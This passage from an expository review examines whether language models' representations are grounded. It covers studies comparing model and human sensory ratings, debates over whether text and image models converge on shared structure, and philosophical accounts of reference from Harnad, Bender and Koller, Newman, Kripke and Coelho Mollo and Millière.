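These are Spearman correlations with the average human rating. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025) added two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, and also compared each model with individual raters to see whether it agreed with a person about as well as another person did. GPT-4 showed no sign of falling short of this standard on any of the seven non-sensory dimensions, but it fell short on two of the six senses and three of the five body parts. The other three models fell short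 on every sense and every body part.

*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports a less favourable result for GPT-4. Larger models were closer to people, but all the GPT models tested, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, differed from people more than people differed from each other.

Comparing ratings one dimension at a time can miss how the dimensions combine. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people consider pasta more similar to noodles than to roses. Xu and colleagues therefore treated each word's ratings as a list of numbers, computed the distances between words, and compared the models' distances with people's. For the two GPT models together, the match was only about 0.02 lower for the sensory dimensions than for the non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower for the action dimensions. For the Google models, the match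 was more than 0.2 lower for both the sensory and action dimensions.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on actions. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or representing an action may depend on having a body. More text about movement should improve the results if the first explanation is right, so researchers can test one against the other.

### Did pictures help?

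GPT-3.5 and PaLM trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini also trained on images. Xu and colleagues asked whether the newer model in each pair had improved most on dimensions related to vision. They measured improvement with the Fisher transformation,

z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which gives more credit for a gain near the top of the scale, where there is little room left. By this measure, GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was 1.26 for how easy a thing is to imagine, 0.72 for sight, 0.26 for the foot or leg and 0.19 for good or bad.

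GPT-4 and Gemini improved more on dimensions where people's ratings correlate more strongly with their ratings for sight. The strength of that correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% in Gemini's. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images helped. But the models in each pair also differ in their text, size and later training, and there are only two pairs.

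Other models make the explanation less convincing. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which trained on text, performed comparably to GPT-4. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) later reported in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* that GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images, did worst of all on sight, with a correlation of −0.08 before any further training. Training on images is therefore neither clearly necessary nor sufficient for good ratings.

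### What comes to mind

Rating tasks specify which quality a model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) used a more open task with 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They asked each model for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". They then sorted the answers into four categories: senses and actions, feelings and internal states, social matters, and word associations.

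For each of four categories, the study measured the share of a model's answers to each word that fell into that category, then correlated those shares with people's. No model's correlation averaged more than about 0.37 across the categories, while the expected correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

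The human answers to this task came from a German study, while the models worked with English translations. This may have lowered the models' scores, but a second experiment with a different list of words gave much the same result (0.33 at best, compared with 0.91 between people). Another model sorted the answers, but when people sorted the answers of three models instead, the average correlation changed by only 0.014.

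When the same models instead rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people. Larger models did better on this task. So the models have much of the relevant information, but when they answer freely, they don't use it as people do.

Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the activations of two small Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, though choosing it from a pool of candidates would tend to raise the figure. But strengthening a feature also changed the answers in the expected direction, which is evidence that the model can use these features. For example, strengthening the feature for social content raised the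 share of social properties by 14.7%.

### What people born blind know

People who have never seen colours are the closest human comparison to a text-only model. Abdou and colleagues cite experiments in which people blind from birth showed a good understanding of which colours are similar and what colours objects have. Sight is therefore not necessary for this kind of knowledge, although philosophers since Locke and Hume have doubted that such people could learn much about colour.

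Xu and colleagues point out that blind people can also use touch and internal sensations, which give them knowledge that correlates with what people learn through sight, so what blind people know doesn't show that language is sufficient. A blind person can feel the shape of a flower and learn from talking to others while holding it. A text-only model can't do either, but it has far more text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. If a model matches people's colour ratings, that shows text can contain the information, but blind people may still get it in a different way.

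Knowledge can come through language by report or by inference. Someone may know that polar bears are white because other people have told her. She may also infer that a stoat has fur because she knows that stoats are mammals, even if nobody has ever told her so. Both routes can lead to the same correct answer, so a high correlation with sighted people's answers doesn't show which route was used.

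Their mistakes should differ, though. Someone who relies on reports should do best on features that people often mention and know little about the rest. Someone who relies on inference can be right about features nobody mentions, but will make mistakes about exceptions, such as assuming that a naked mole-rat has fur if no one has explained its name to her. The same test would work for models, and researchers with access to the training text could count how often it mentions each feature. The models that located a hidden city from distances show that inference of this general kind is possible, but the studies of colour and sensory ratings don't show how much their models relied on it.

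### What can human ratings validate?

People can see, hear and touch, so their ratings can provide a check on a text-only model, but how independent that check is depends on what the raters did. In Marjieh and colleagues' pitch experiment, participants wore headphones and compared actual tones. In the large surveys that Xu and colleagues used, participants read a word and rated how much they experienced it through each sense. A rater who has never touched a walrus still has to give the word a rating for touch, and may base it on what she has read.

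Published ratings may also be in the training text, since both large surveys and the older ratings for colour, loudness, taste and timbre are public. GPT-3.5 can't have simply memorised the survey answers for sight, or its correlation would have been much higher than 0.27, but a later model's higher score could come from memorisation. Marjieh and colleagues partly avoided this problem by collecting new ratings for pitch and consonants.

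Agreement can also come directly from training on ratings. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of English words, which raised the match between its similarity table and people's from 0.192 to 0.724. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the match on English words to 0.577, so the model had learned more than the answers for particular words. Wu and colleagues say the training reorganised the model's representations. The model may also have already had much of the information and learned how people use the scale. Either way, it gained no new sensory input, so closer agreement with people isn't evidence of anything like perception.

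*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if a model's representations are indistinguishable from those of a learner with senses, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters for the question being studied. This is reasonable for a narrow question, but eleven ratings per word can't reveal a difference in anything those ratings leave out, such as whether someone could recognise the object by touch.

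Finally, agreement with people isn't always agreement with physical measurement. People hear notes an octave apart as especially alike, although frequency readings alone give no reason to treat them that way. Colour names also vary between languages. Russian has separate basic words for dark and light blue, and when Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 330 colour codes in English and Russian, it divided them differently in the two languages, roughly as native speakers do. This is good evidence that GPT-4 has learned how English and Russian speakers name colours. But an instrument's reading of a colour doesn't depend on the language used to name it, so the two sets of answers can't both be checked against a single physical boundary between light and dark blue.

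## Do text models and image models arrive at the same structure?

People who rate the similarity of colours have also read about colours, so their ratings aren't fully separate from a language model's training text. A network trained only on photographs is a better candidate for evidence from outside that text. If it places wolves close to dogs and far from teapots, and a network trained only on text does the same with the words, the match can't come from one network copying the other.

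*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023) argues that text and photographs are independent sources of data whose only common source of bias is the world. It concludes that if language models and vision models organise things alike, it must be because both model the world. This argument depends on how closely the models' structures match and on whether text and photographs really are independent.

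In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three co-authors proposed a stronger claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, whether they train on text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things outside. If the hypothesis is true, the representations of text and image models must become more alike as the models improve.

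### Rotating photographs onto words

Li and colleagues compared 14 language models, including Llama-2, with 14 image models. For each concept, they averaged an image model's activations over many photographs and a language model's activations over Wikipedia sentences containing the word. They then looked for the rotation R that brings the two sets of vectors closest together, by minimising

‖RA − B‖,

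where A holds the image vectors and B the word vectors. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it can't stretch or bend one space to fit the other, as the weights of an ordinary probe can. It still has plenty of freedom, because a rotation in 1,000 dimensions has 499,500 adjustable angles. For this reason, the researchers fitted it on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest.

The study rotated the image vector for each held-out concept into the language model's space and listed the nearest of 79,059 words and phrases. With the best combinations of models, a correct name was among the nearest 100 for about 64% of concepts and among the nearest 10 for up to one in five. Picking 100 names at random would succeed 0.15% of the time, and a mapping based only on word length and frequency succeeded 0.6% of the time. Larger language models did better.

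This is good evidence that the two spaces have something in common, but a match within 100 words is loose. Li and colleagues say that 100 neighbouring words correspond roughly to a coarse class of meanings. In one of their examples, the words nearest to photographs of a royal palm include "palm" and "royal palm", but also "palais" and "palatines", which resemble "palm" only in spelling.

### Counting shared neighbours

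Huh and co-authors relied on a measure that requires no fitting, the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Take n photographs, each with a caption. For photograph i, let A(i) be the k other photographs that the image model represents most similarly, and let B(i) be the k items whose captions the language model represents most similarly to caption i. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

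score = (1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

Here is an invented example with six items and k = 2.

| Item | Nearest two by image | Nearest two by text | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Basketball, lemon | Lemon, glass of juice | 0.5 |
| Basketball | Orange, tennis ball | Tennis ball, racket | 0.5 |
| Lemon | Tennis ball, orange | Orange, glass of juice | 0.5 |
| Tennis ball | Lemon, basketball | Racket, basketball | 0.5 |
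| Racket | Tennis ball, basketball | Tennis ball, basketball | 1 |
| Glass of juice | Orange, lemon | Orange, lemon | 1 |

The score is 4/6, or about 0.67. An orange looks like a basketball, but people write about it together with lemons and juice, so only one of its neighbours is the same in both models.

Two unrelated models would share some neighbours by chance. Their expected score is k/(n − 1), which is 0.4 in this example, so a score of 0.67 is only 0.27 above chance. Huh and co-authors used 10 neighbours among 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia, so their chance level was 10/1,023, just under 1%.

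*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 on those pairs for OpenLLaMA, a text-only model, and DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. This means the two models share an average of 1.35 of each item's 10 neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. They agree far more than unrelated models would but still disagree about most neighbours. The main evidence for convergence was that more capable language models had higher scores.

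### Similarity that comes from size

Similarity scores can rise with model size for purely statistical reasons, even if the models aren't becoming more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this can happen.

One is width, the number of numbers in each activation. It mainly affects global measures, which compare the models' complete tables of similarities instead of short lists of neighbours. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

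CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where K and L are the two tables after centring, which removes their row and column averages. With activations made of many unrelated random numbers, any two different items have a similarity near zero, while each item is perfectly similar to itself. Both tables then have large values down the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere, so they match even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues show that this spurious similarity grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of items. In their comparison of text and image models, that ratio went as high as 8.

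The choice of layers can also inflate the similarity score. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of an image model, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best score. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs, and the best of 768 scores will be higher than a typical one even if the scores differ only by chance. This effect is larger for deeper models because they have more pairs to compare.

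Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They reassign the captions so that photographs no longer have their own, recompute the best score over all layers, and repeat this hundreds of times. The level τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero:

corrected score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

Suppose a pair of small models has a CKA of 0.40 and a shuffled level of 0.25, and a pair of large models has a CKA of 0.50 and a shuffled level of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the apparent improvement with size becomes a slight decline.

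The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of models, tested on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. This is unsurprising because that score's chance level depends on k and n but not on width.

Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement or even on how far apart the neighbours are. They consider this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with identical structure would also have the same neighbours.

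### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Two models can agree on a picture's nearest neighbours without agreeing on detail. A set of 1,024 assorted Wikipedia pictures may contain only a handful of cars, so a car's 10 nearest neighbours will include most of the other cars and perhaps some lorries. Both models may choose these neighbours because the set contains nothing closer.

Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the same 1,024 items as queries but searching for their neighbours in larger collections, up to 15 million image–caption pairs from the web. The score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with 10 neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with only the nearest neighbour. A score of 0.008 means that the models share about one neighbour for every 12 queries. This is still thousands of times the chance level, but most of the matches they examined in the large collections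 were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

Each model had found closer neighbours by its own measure of similarity. For a photograph of a car, an image model may now find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of language models and pairs of image models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same large collections, so the fall does not happen to every pair of networks.

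When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, which is 150,000 neighbours for 15 million pictures, the score changed little as the collection grew. They conclude that text and image models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

The convergence trend also depended on the number of neighbours. With a million pictures and 10 neighbours, more capable language models no longer matched DINOv2 better, but with the nearest 1% they did. Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend on the original 1,024 items extended to newer models, and the result depended on how they measured capability. When they used tests of reasoning and knowledge, alignment levelled off, and a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average would have (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). The trend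 partly continued when they used how well a model predicts text (R² = 0.49) or a test of commonsense sentence completion (R² = 0.30).

Short captions could explain some of the disagreement, since a caption with only the words "a car" gives a language model no information about the car's pose. To check, the researchers had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. They then compared whole tables of similarities using representational similarity analysis, the method used for colour words. Agreement between text and image models stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. It was then only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two image models, so missing detail explains only part of the disagreement.

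One result fits their conclusion less well. With long captions, agreement between text and image models on photographs in the same category was 77% to 85% as high as agreement between two image models. The ratio was similar for the averages of whole categories, at about 84% (a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models). The models therefore do seem to share a fair amount of structure within categories when the captions are long. But Gemini wrote those captions from the photographs, which links text to pictures more directly than ordinary prose does.

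### Trees, distances and scale

Two replies in late 2026 disputed how to read these findings. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in two ways. CKA covers the whole collection and depends on exact similarities, while the neighbour score covers small neighbourhoods and depends only on which items are close. Either difference could explain why one trend survived the correction and the other did not.

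Separating them required a global measure that ignores exact distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length and no loops. A tree of 1,024 items has 1,023 links. The new score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. After the shuffling correction, this score still rose with model size, much as the neighbour score did.

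They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, by giving each link the weight

exp(−|log a − log b| / τ),

where a and b are its lengths in the two models, each relative to the model's typical long distance. (This τ sets how strict the comparison is and has nothing to do with the shuffled level.) If τ is 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts as 0.39 of a match, and if τ is 0.01, it counts as almost nothing. The average score fell to 35% of its original value at the first setting and 5.5% at the second. The neighbour score fell by nearly as much under the same rule.

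A stricter rule has to lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The more informative result is that the scores also rose less with model size as the rule became stricter. They conclude that models converge on relations, both nearby and across the whole collection, and much less on distances.

However, the tree may reveal less about the whole collection than it appears to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. Across 136 pairs of text and image models, these links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the score for a single nearest neighbour. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs. This shows some agreement across the whole collection, but the researchers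 could not establish that it is stronger in larger models.

Shi and colleagues also think that the fall Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly due to scale. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, while ten among 15 million are the nearest 0.00007%, so the larger test compares the models over much shorter distances. In their own experiment, when they enlarged a collection of photographs from 256 to 16,384 but still used 10 neighbours, the median score for text–image pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

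From their fitted slopes, one can work out how much each doubling of the collection lowers the score.

| Pair of models | Fall in the score per doubling |
|---|---|
| Two copies of a language model with different random starts | Under 1% |
| Two image models | 14% |
| A text model and an image model | 33% |
| Unrelated models (chance) | 50% |

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Koepke and colleagues had already said that a larger collection tests finer distinctions, and designed their experiment to do that. The collection's size explains why the score can fall, but not why each doubling lowers it more than twice as much for a text model and an image model as for two image models. That difference must come from the models or their data, and it supports the view that text and images lead to different fine structure.

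The objection to the shuffling correction is more serious. The correction uses the best score over all layers, so the shuffled level tends to come from the pair of layers with the most spurious similarity, which may not be the pair that matches best. In the earlier example, the large models' shuffled level of 0.40 could come from different layers than their score of 0.50, and subtracting it would then remove too much. When Shi and colleagues applied the correction, the correlation between CKA and model size fell from 0.68 to −0.85 for the first Llama models but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia, another family. At layers chosen in advance, corrected CKA still rose with size in all four families they tested.

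But their explanation is incomplete. They had predicted that correcting each pair of layers separately, before taking the maximum, would preserve the trend for Llama, but the trend reversed. Two of the four families have only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically convincing. In another family, normalising the activations differently reversed the trends for both CKA and the neighbour score. Shi and colleagues say that global convergence remains an open question, and a trend that changes sign with such choices is weak evidence for or against it.

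### Putting an elephant where the dog is

All these measures compare representations without testing what the models do with them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) transferred a vector from one model to another to see whether it would have the same effect there.

Their method gives each word a vector at a given layer, pointing in the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at that point or later in the text. They computed these vectors for several language models and for Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They then used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from each language model's vectors to those of Qwen3-VL, and tested it on other words.

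In the main example, researchers subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" in Llama 3.1, a text-only model, rotated the result, and added it to Qwen3-VL's activations for a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then identified the animal as an elephant. When the picture showed two dogs side by side and the researchers edited only one half, 92% of tests had the model identify the new object in that half alone. Pasting in a real photograph of the object worked 90% of the time, and a rotation fitted to mismatched words never worked.

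Word associations account for some of this. On whole photographs, rotated static vectors from GloVe changed the answer 51% of the time. The language models' vectors changed it 74% of the time with the rotation reduced to the same 300 dimensions, and 87% without that restriction. Some of the edit's effect also doesn't depend on the picture, since the edit made Qwen3-VL name the new object 26% of the time on a plain grey image.

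This is stronger evidence that the two models share a usable structure than a similarity score would be. It is less convincing as evidence that they arrived at that structure independently, because Qwen3-VL trained on images and text together and answers in words, so it could easily have learned the structure from language.

Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never processed text and had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. A rotated word vector multiplied the odds of the matching category by about 20, compared with the other categories, and the transfer also worked in the opposite direction. But on a logarithmic scale, the effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own vector. Two-thirds of the effect also went to related categories. Among these, the right category gained the most in 47% of tests,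 compared with 29% expected by chance. So here too, mostly the broad category transfers.

DINOv2 and its successor, which were trained without text or categories, did not align with language models on this measure. They scored 0.140, below the 0.174 for networks with random settings. This failure may reflect the method more than the models, because the measure depends on a model's outputs, and these models have no outputs that correspond to words until a researcher adds some. They do align with language models when researchers compare their activations directly. But the causal evidence is still missing for the image models that have the least connection to language.

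### How separate are the witnesses?

Li and colleagues left CLIP out of their main comparison because it was trained on both images and text. But people's words can also influence an image model in less obvious ways.

| Image model | Training data | How people's words could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with their captions | The captions, and the choice of images |
| ResNet, ImageNet classifiers | Photographs with category labels | The categories, and the choice of photographs |
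| MAE | The same kind of photographs, without labels | The choice of photographs |
| DINOv2 | Images without captions or labels | The choice of images |

A category number contains no text, but people chose "royal palm" as a category and decided which photographs belonged in it. In the study by Li and colleagues, the ResNet models, which were trained on such categories, matched language models best, and the MAE models, which were trained without them, matched worst. We would expect this if human categories contributed to the match, although the networks also differ in design. The categories can't explain all of it, since even the weakest results were far above chance, and the score of 0.135 on Wikipedia pictures came from DINOv2, which was also trained without category labels.

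The test items also link the two sides. The 1,024 pairs come from Wikipedia, whose text many language models train on, and where people choose a picture to illustrate an article and then write a caption to describe it. If both models group the cars together, this shows only that the image model can recognise cars and that the captions mention them. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using sentences that were not written about the photographs, but those photographs were already sorted under the nouns they tested.

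Even when an image model is trained without captions or categories, the people who took its photographs are often the same people who write text, with the same interests. They record weddings more often than dentist appointments, and cakes appear beside flowers in both their pictures and their prose. That pattern is real, but it reflects what people do and choose to record. Photographs can supply some of what text omits, such as the colour of bananas, but not what both omit. If few people visit a village, there will be few photographs of it and few sentences about it, so a text model and an image model could agree about it while both represent it poorly for the same reason.

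The argument requires that text and photographs have only the world in common, but human selection also shapes both. The odds calculation for the invented town of Eskby showed how much even a small chance of a shared source can weaken agreement as evidence. The problem is milder here, because a misprint can't spread from a web page into a photograph. Human selection is more likely to affect which things a model represents, and how finely, than to make it represent unrelated things, such as wolves and teapots, as similar.

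Other kinds of recordings would help only if they also reduced people's influence on the data. Koepke and colleagues repeated their test with 100,000 videos and 100,000 sound recordings. The results resembled those for photographs, except that more capable language models did not match the sound model any better than less capable ones did, possibly because the captions were short. Although a microphone is a different sensor from a camera, people still chose what to record and wrote the captions. Koepke and colleagues also cite work that found weaker alignment between text and models trained only on three-dimensional shapes, unless the researchers carefully selected which part of the representation to compare.

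A better design would select images by a fixed rule. Satellites photograph empty land as well as famous cities, and coordinates can link an image to a place without a caption. A researcher could train one model only on satellite images, give a text-only model the names of the same towns, and count how many of each town's nearest neighbours are the same in both models' representations. The comparison would have to be made within countries, because differences in climate and building style between countries would otherwise produce the same coarse agreement that made country averages look so good in the tests on Llama-2. If the models agreed on which towns within a country resemble each other, that would be hard to attribute to photographers' habits, but it would not show whether either model's representations refer to those towns.

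Another option is to compare models whose training data come from different periods. The language model trained on text from before 1913 could not have learned from captions of modern photographs or from descriptions by people who had seen them. It could be compared with an image model trained on recent, unlabelled photographs, but only on things that existed in both periods, such as horses, bridges and bread. This would remove the direct links between the texts and the pictures but not the shared human interests behind them, because people have photographed and written about such things for similar reasons in both periods.

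## Does an accurate representation refer to the world?

Word counts can recover the map of a place that doesn't exist. Louwerse and Benesh (2012) counted how often the names of Tolkien's cities occur together in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*, and the counts predicted where those cities lie on the map of Middle-earth. They also asked people who had read the books and people who had memorised a map to place the cities. The two groups gave very similar estimates, but the word counts predicted the readers' estimates better than those of the people who had memorised a map.

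The method works for much the same reason as it did with American newspapers, because Tolkien tended to write about neighbouring places together. So recovering a map doesn't by itself show that a representation is connected to a real place. Suppose a probe on a language model located Minas Tirith and its neighbours with an R² of 0.9. The probe would be accurate when checked against Tolkien's map, the only standard available, but Minas Tirith doesn't exist. Some philosophers think that fictional names refer to abstract objects created by authors, but those objects have no physical location either.

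A representation can also refer to something without being accurate. Someone who thinks Lagos is still the capital of Nigeria, which it was until 1991, is mistaken about Lagos, so their belief must refer to Lagos. A theory of reference therefore has to explain how an inaccurate representation can still refer to something.

### A dictionary and an octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The argument has four steps:

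1. A symbolic program has access only to symbols and to rules for combining them by their shape.
2. Looking up a symbol only ever leads to more symbols.
3. Nothing inside the program therefore connects any symbol to a thing.
4. People can still interpret the symbols, but in that case the meaning comes from the people.

Harnad was writing about programs with hand-written symbols, and he hoped that neural networks would help by connecting symbols to the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that text-only language models seem to have the same difficulty, with lists of numbers in place of symbols. The match isn't exact, because a programmer can choose any symbol for Lagos, while a language model's numbers for "Lagos" depend on how people use the word and carry information about where the city is. The rest of the debate is about whether that information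 counts as a connection to the city, and so refutes the third step.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument against language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself.

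1. The octopus receives only the form of the messages.
2. The meaning of a message is a relation between its form and what its sender intends to communicate.
3. The form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover that relation.
4. A model trained only on text is in the octopus's position, so it can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail when a castaway asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. But if the octopus's answers could be perfect, no test of its answers can support or weaken the argument.

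The third premise is the easiest to attack. Models have worked out the position of a hidden city and the layout of an invented one from sentences alone, so form can determine much about how things are arranged. But the Middle-earth result shows that capturing how things are arranged is not enough to refer to them. The second premise is partly a definition, and anyone who thinks a state can be about Lagos without a speaker's intention behind it will reject that premise.

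*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends that premise. One expression can refer to different things on different occasions. "Lagos", for example, can refer to the Nigerian city or to a town on the south coast of Portugal. The speaker's intentions therefore have to settle which one is meant, and the paper argues that language models lack the attitudes this requires.

An experiment could test part of that claim. After a sentence about Nigeria, a model's activation for "Lagos" might encode a position in West Africa, and after one about Portuguese beaches, a position in Portugal. If swapping the two activations also swapped the model's answers, then something in the model would be selecting which Lagos is meant, a role the paper assigns to intentions. The experiment would not show whether that something is an intention.

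### Five things called grounding

Much of the confusion comes from the word "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of it, illustrated here with the representation of "Lagos".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "Lagos" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | The city |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the noise of its traffic |
| Relational | Other words, such as "Nigeria" and "port" |
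| Communicative | What two people in a conversation have agreed to mean by the word |
| Epistemic | An entry in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other kinds connect one representation to another, whose reference also needs explaining. This applies to Harnad's own solution too, since a stored image of Lagos needs something to make it refer to the city.

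Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network then learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its representation of "football" would be linked to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But it would still only predict records of other people's encounters with the world, just as a language model predicts other people's sentences. They accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but consider this a difference of degree. If they are right, neither training on pictures nor agreement between text and image models can establish what a representation refers to.

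### When is a matching structure enough?

Perhaps a representation is about whatever its internal relations correspond to. The distances between dots on a map correspond to the distances between cities, and the similarities between a model's vectors for those cities might too.

The mathematician Max Newman found the problem with this in 1928, while criticising Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. He objected that we can always find some matching relation if there are enough items. Given a fork, a spoon and a cup, for example, we can invent a relation called "glimming" that holds for exactly three pairs of them.

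| Fact about cities | Fact about the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Oslo is north of Lagos | The fork glims the spoon |
| Lagos is north of Ushuaia | The spoon glims the cup |
| Oslo is north of Ushuaia | The fork glims the cup |

The structures match perfectly, but the fork doesn't represent Oslo. In logic, a relation is any set of ordered pairs, so each of the six ways to order three items counts as a relation. However we pair the kitchen items with the cities, one of these six will match the order of the cities. So if we know only that some matching relation exists, we know little more than that there are three items.

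The usual reply is that only natural relations count, such as length, and only if the system uses them. The lengths of the kitchen items could have failed to match the cities. If someone fixes the relation, its direction and the pairing of items in advance, a random order of three items matches the cities one time in six, and a random order of ten matches one time in 3,628,800. The philosopher Nicholas Shea is known for the requirement that the system use the relation. The kitchen fails this requirement because nobody uses the length of a fork to find Oslo. Beckmann and colleagues cite this kind of account when they say that the taxi model's internal map meets the conditions for representation.

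Newman's objection also applies to probes. Fitting a probe with thousands of weights means choosing a relation among activations, and a tester with enough freedom could choose one like glimming. Using linear probes and testing them on held-out items both limit that freedom, but only an intervention can show that the model uses the relation.

Even a natural relation that the model uses may not determine what the model refers to. A computer generated the taxi model's training rides from a map of Manhattan. If a game designer had drawn the same street plan for an invented city, the rides could have been identical, and so could the model. Structure and use alone would then give us no reason to say that the model represents Manhattan rather than the invented city. This may be one reason why accounts of structural representation also require causal and historical relations to the thing represented,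 as Coelho Mollo and Millière note.

### Names that pass from person to person

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that a name can refer through a chain of use. Somebody names a thing, and other people pick up the name and intend to use it for the same thing. Portuguese sailors gave Lagos its present name, and someone who hears the name today can use it to refer to the city even if most of what she believes about the city is false.

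Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They argue that a model's words may refer even though its inputs are only strings of text, because those strings have a history of human use. If ants happened to trace the letters "Lagos" in sand, no such history would connect the pattern to the city, so it would refer to nothing, whereas a language model produces the word because people used it to talk about Lagos.

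This view also explains how Middle-earth differs from the real world, even though a probe could give the same R² for places in both. The chain of uses of "Lagos" leads back to a city, while the chain for "Minas Tirith" leads back to Tolkien's writing.

The argument from a word's history is weakest where it requires an intention to use the name as others do. A parrot that says "Lagos" also got the word from people, but few would say it is talking about the city. Defenders could reply that a language model uses the word in many more connections than a parrot does, or that its training serves the same function as an intention. Either reply adds a condition about what happens inside the model, so the word's history is no longer enough to establish reference.

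### States that training selected

In the journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that a system's internal states refer to a thing only if they carry information about it through some causal connection and a history of selection gave them the function of carrying that information.

Smoke meets the first requirement because it carries information about fire, but it doesn't meet the second because carrying that information isn't its function. It therefore can't misrepresent anything. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and on this account evolution selected them for doing so. If one fires when there is no edge, it fails at its function. This explains how a representation can be about something and still be wrong.

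Language models are causally connected to the world through the people who wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, because they learned of it from others. They regard a language model as one more link in that kind of chain.

The selection requirement is harder to meet, because a model that learns to predict the next token succeeds or fails only at matching text. Their main argument therefore concerns later training with human feedback. Workers rank a model's answers, partly by how truthful they are. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model predicts will rank highly. If an internal state survives this process because it helps to produce true answers, it gains the function of tracking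 the facts. The model doesn't have to be right most of the time, since a state can have a function and perform it badly.

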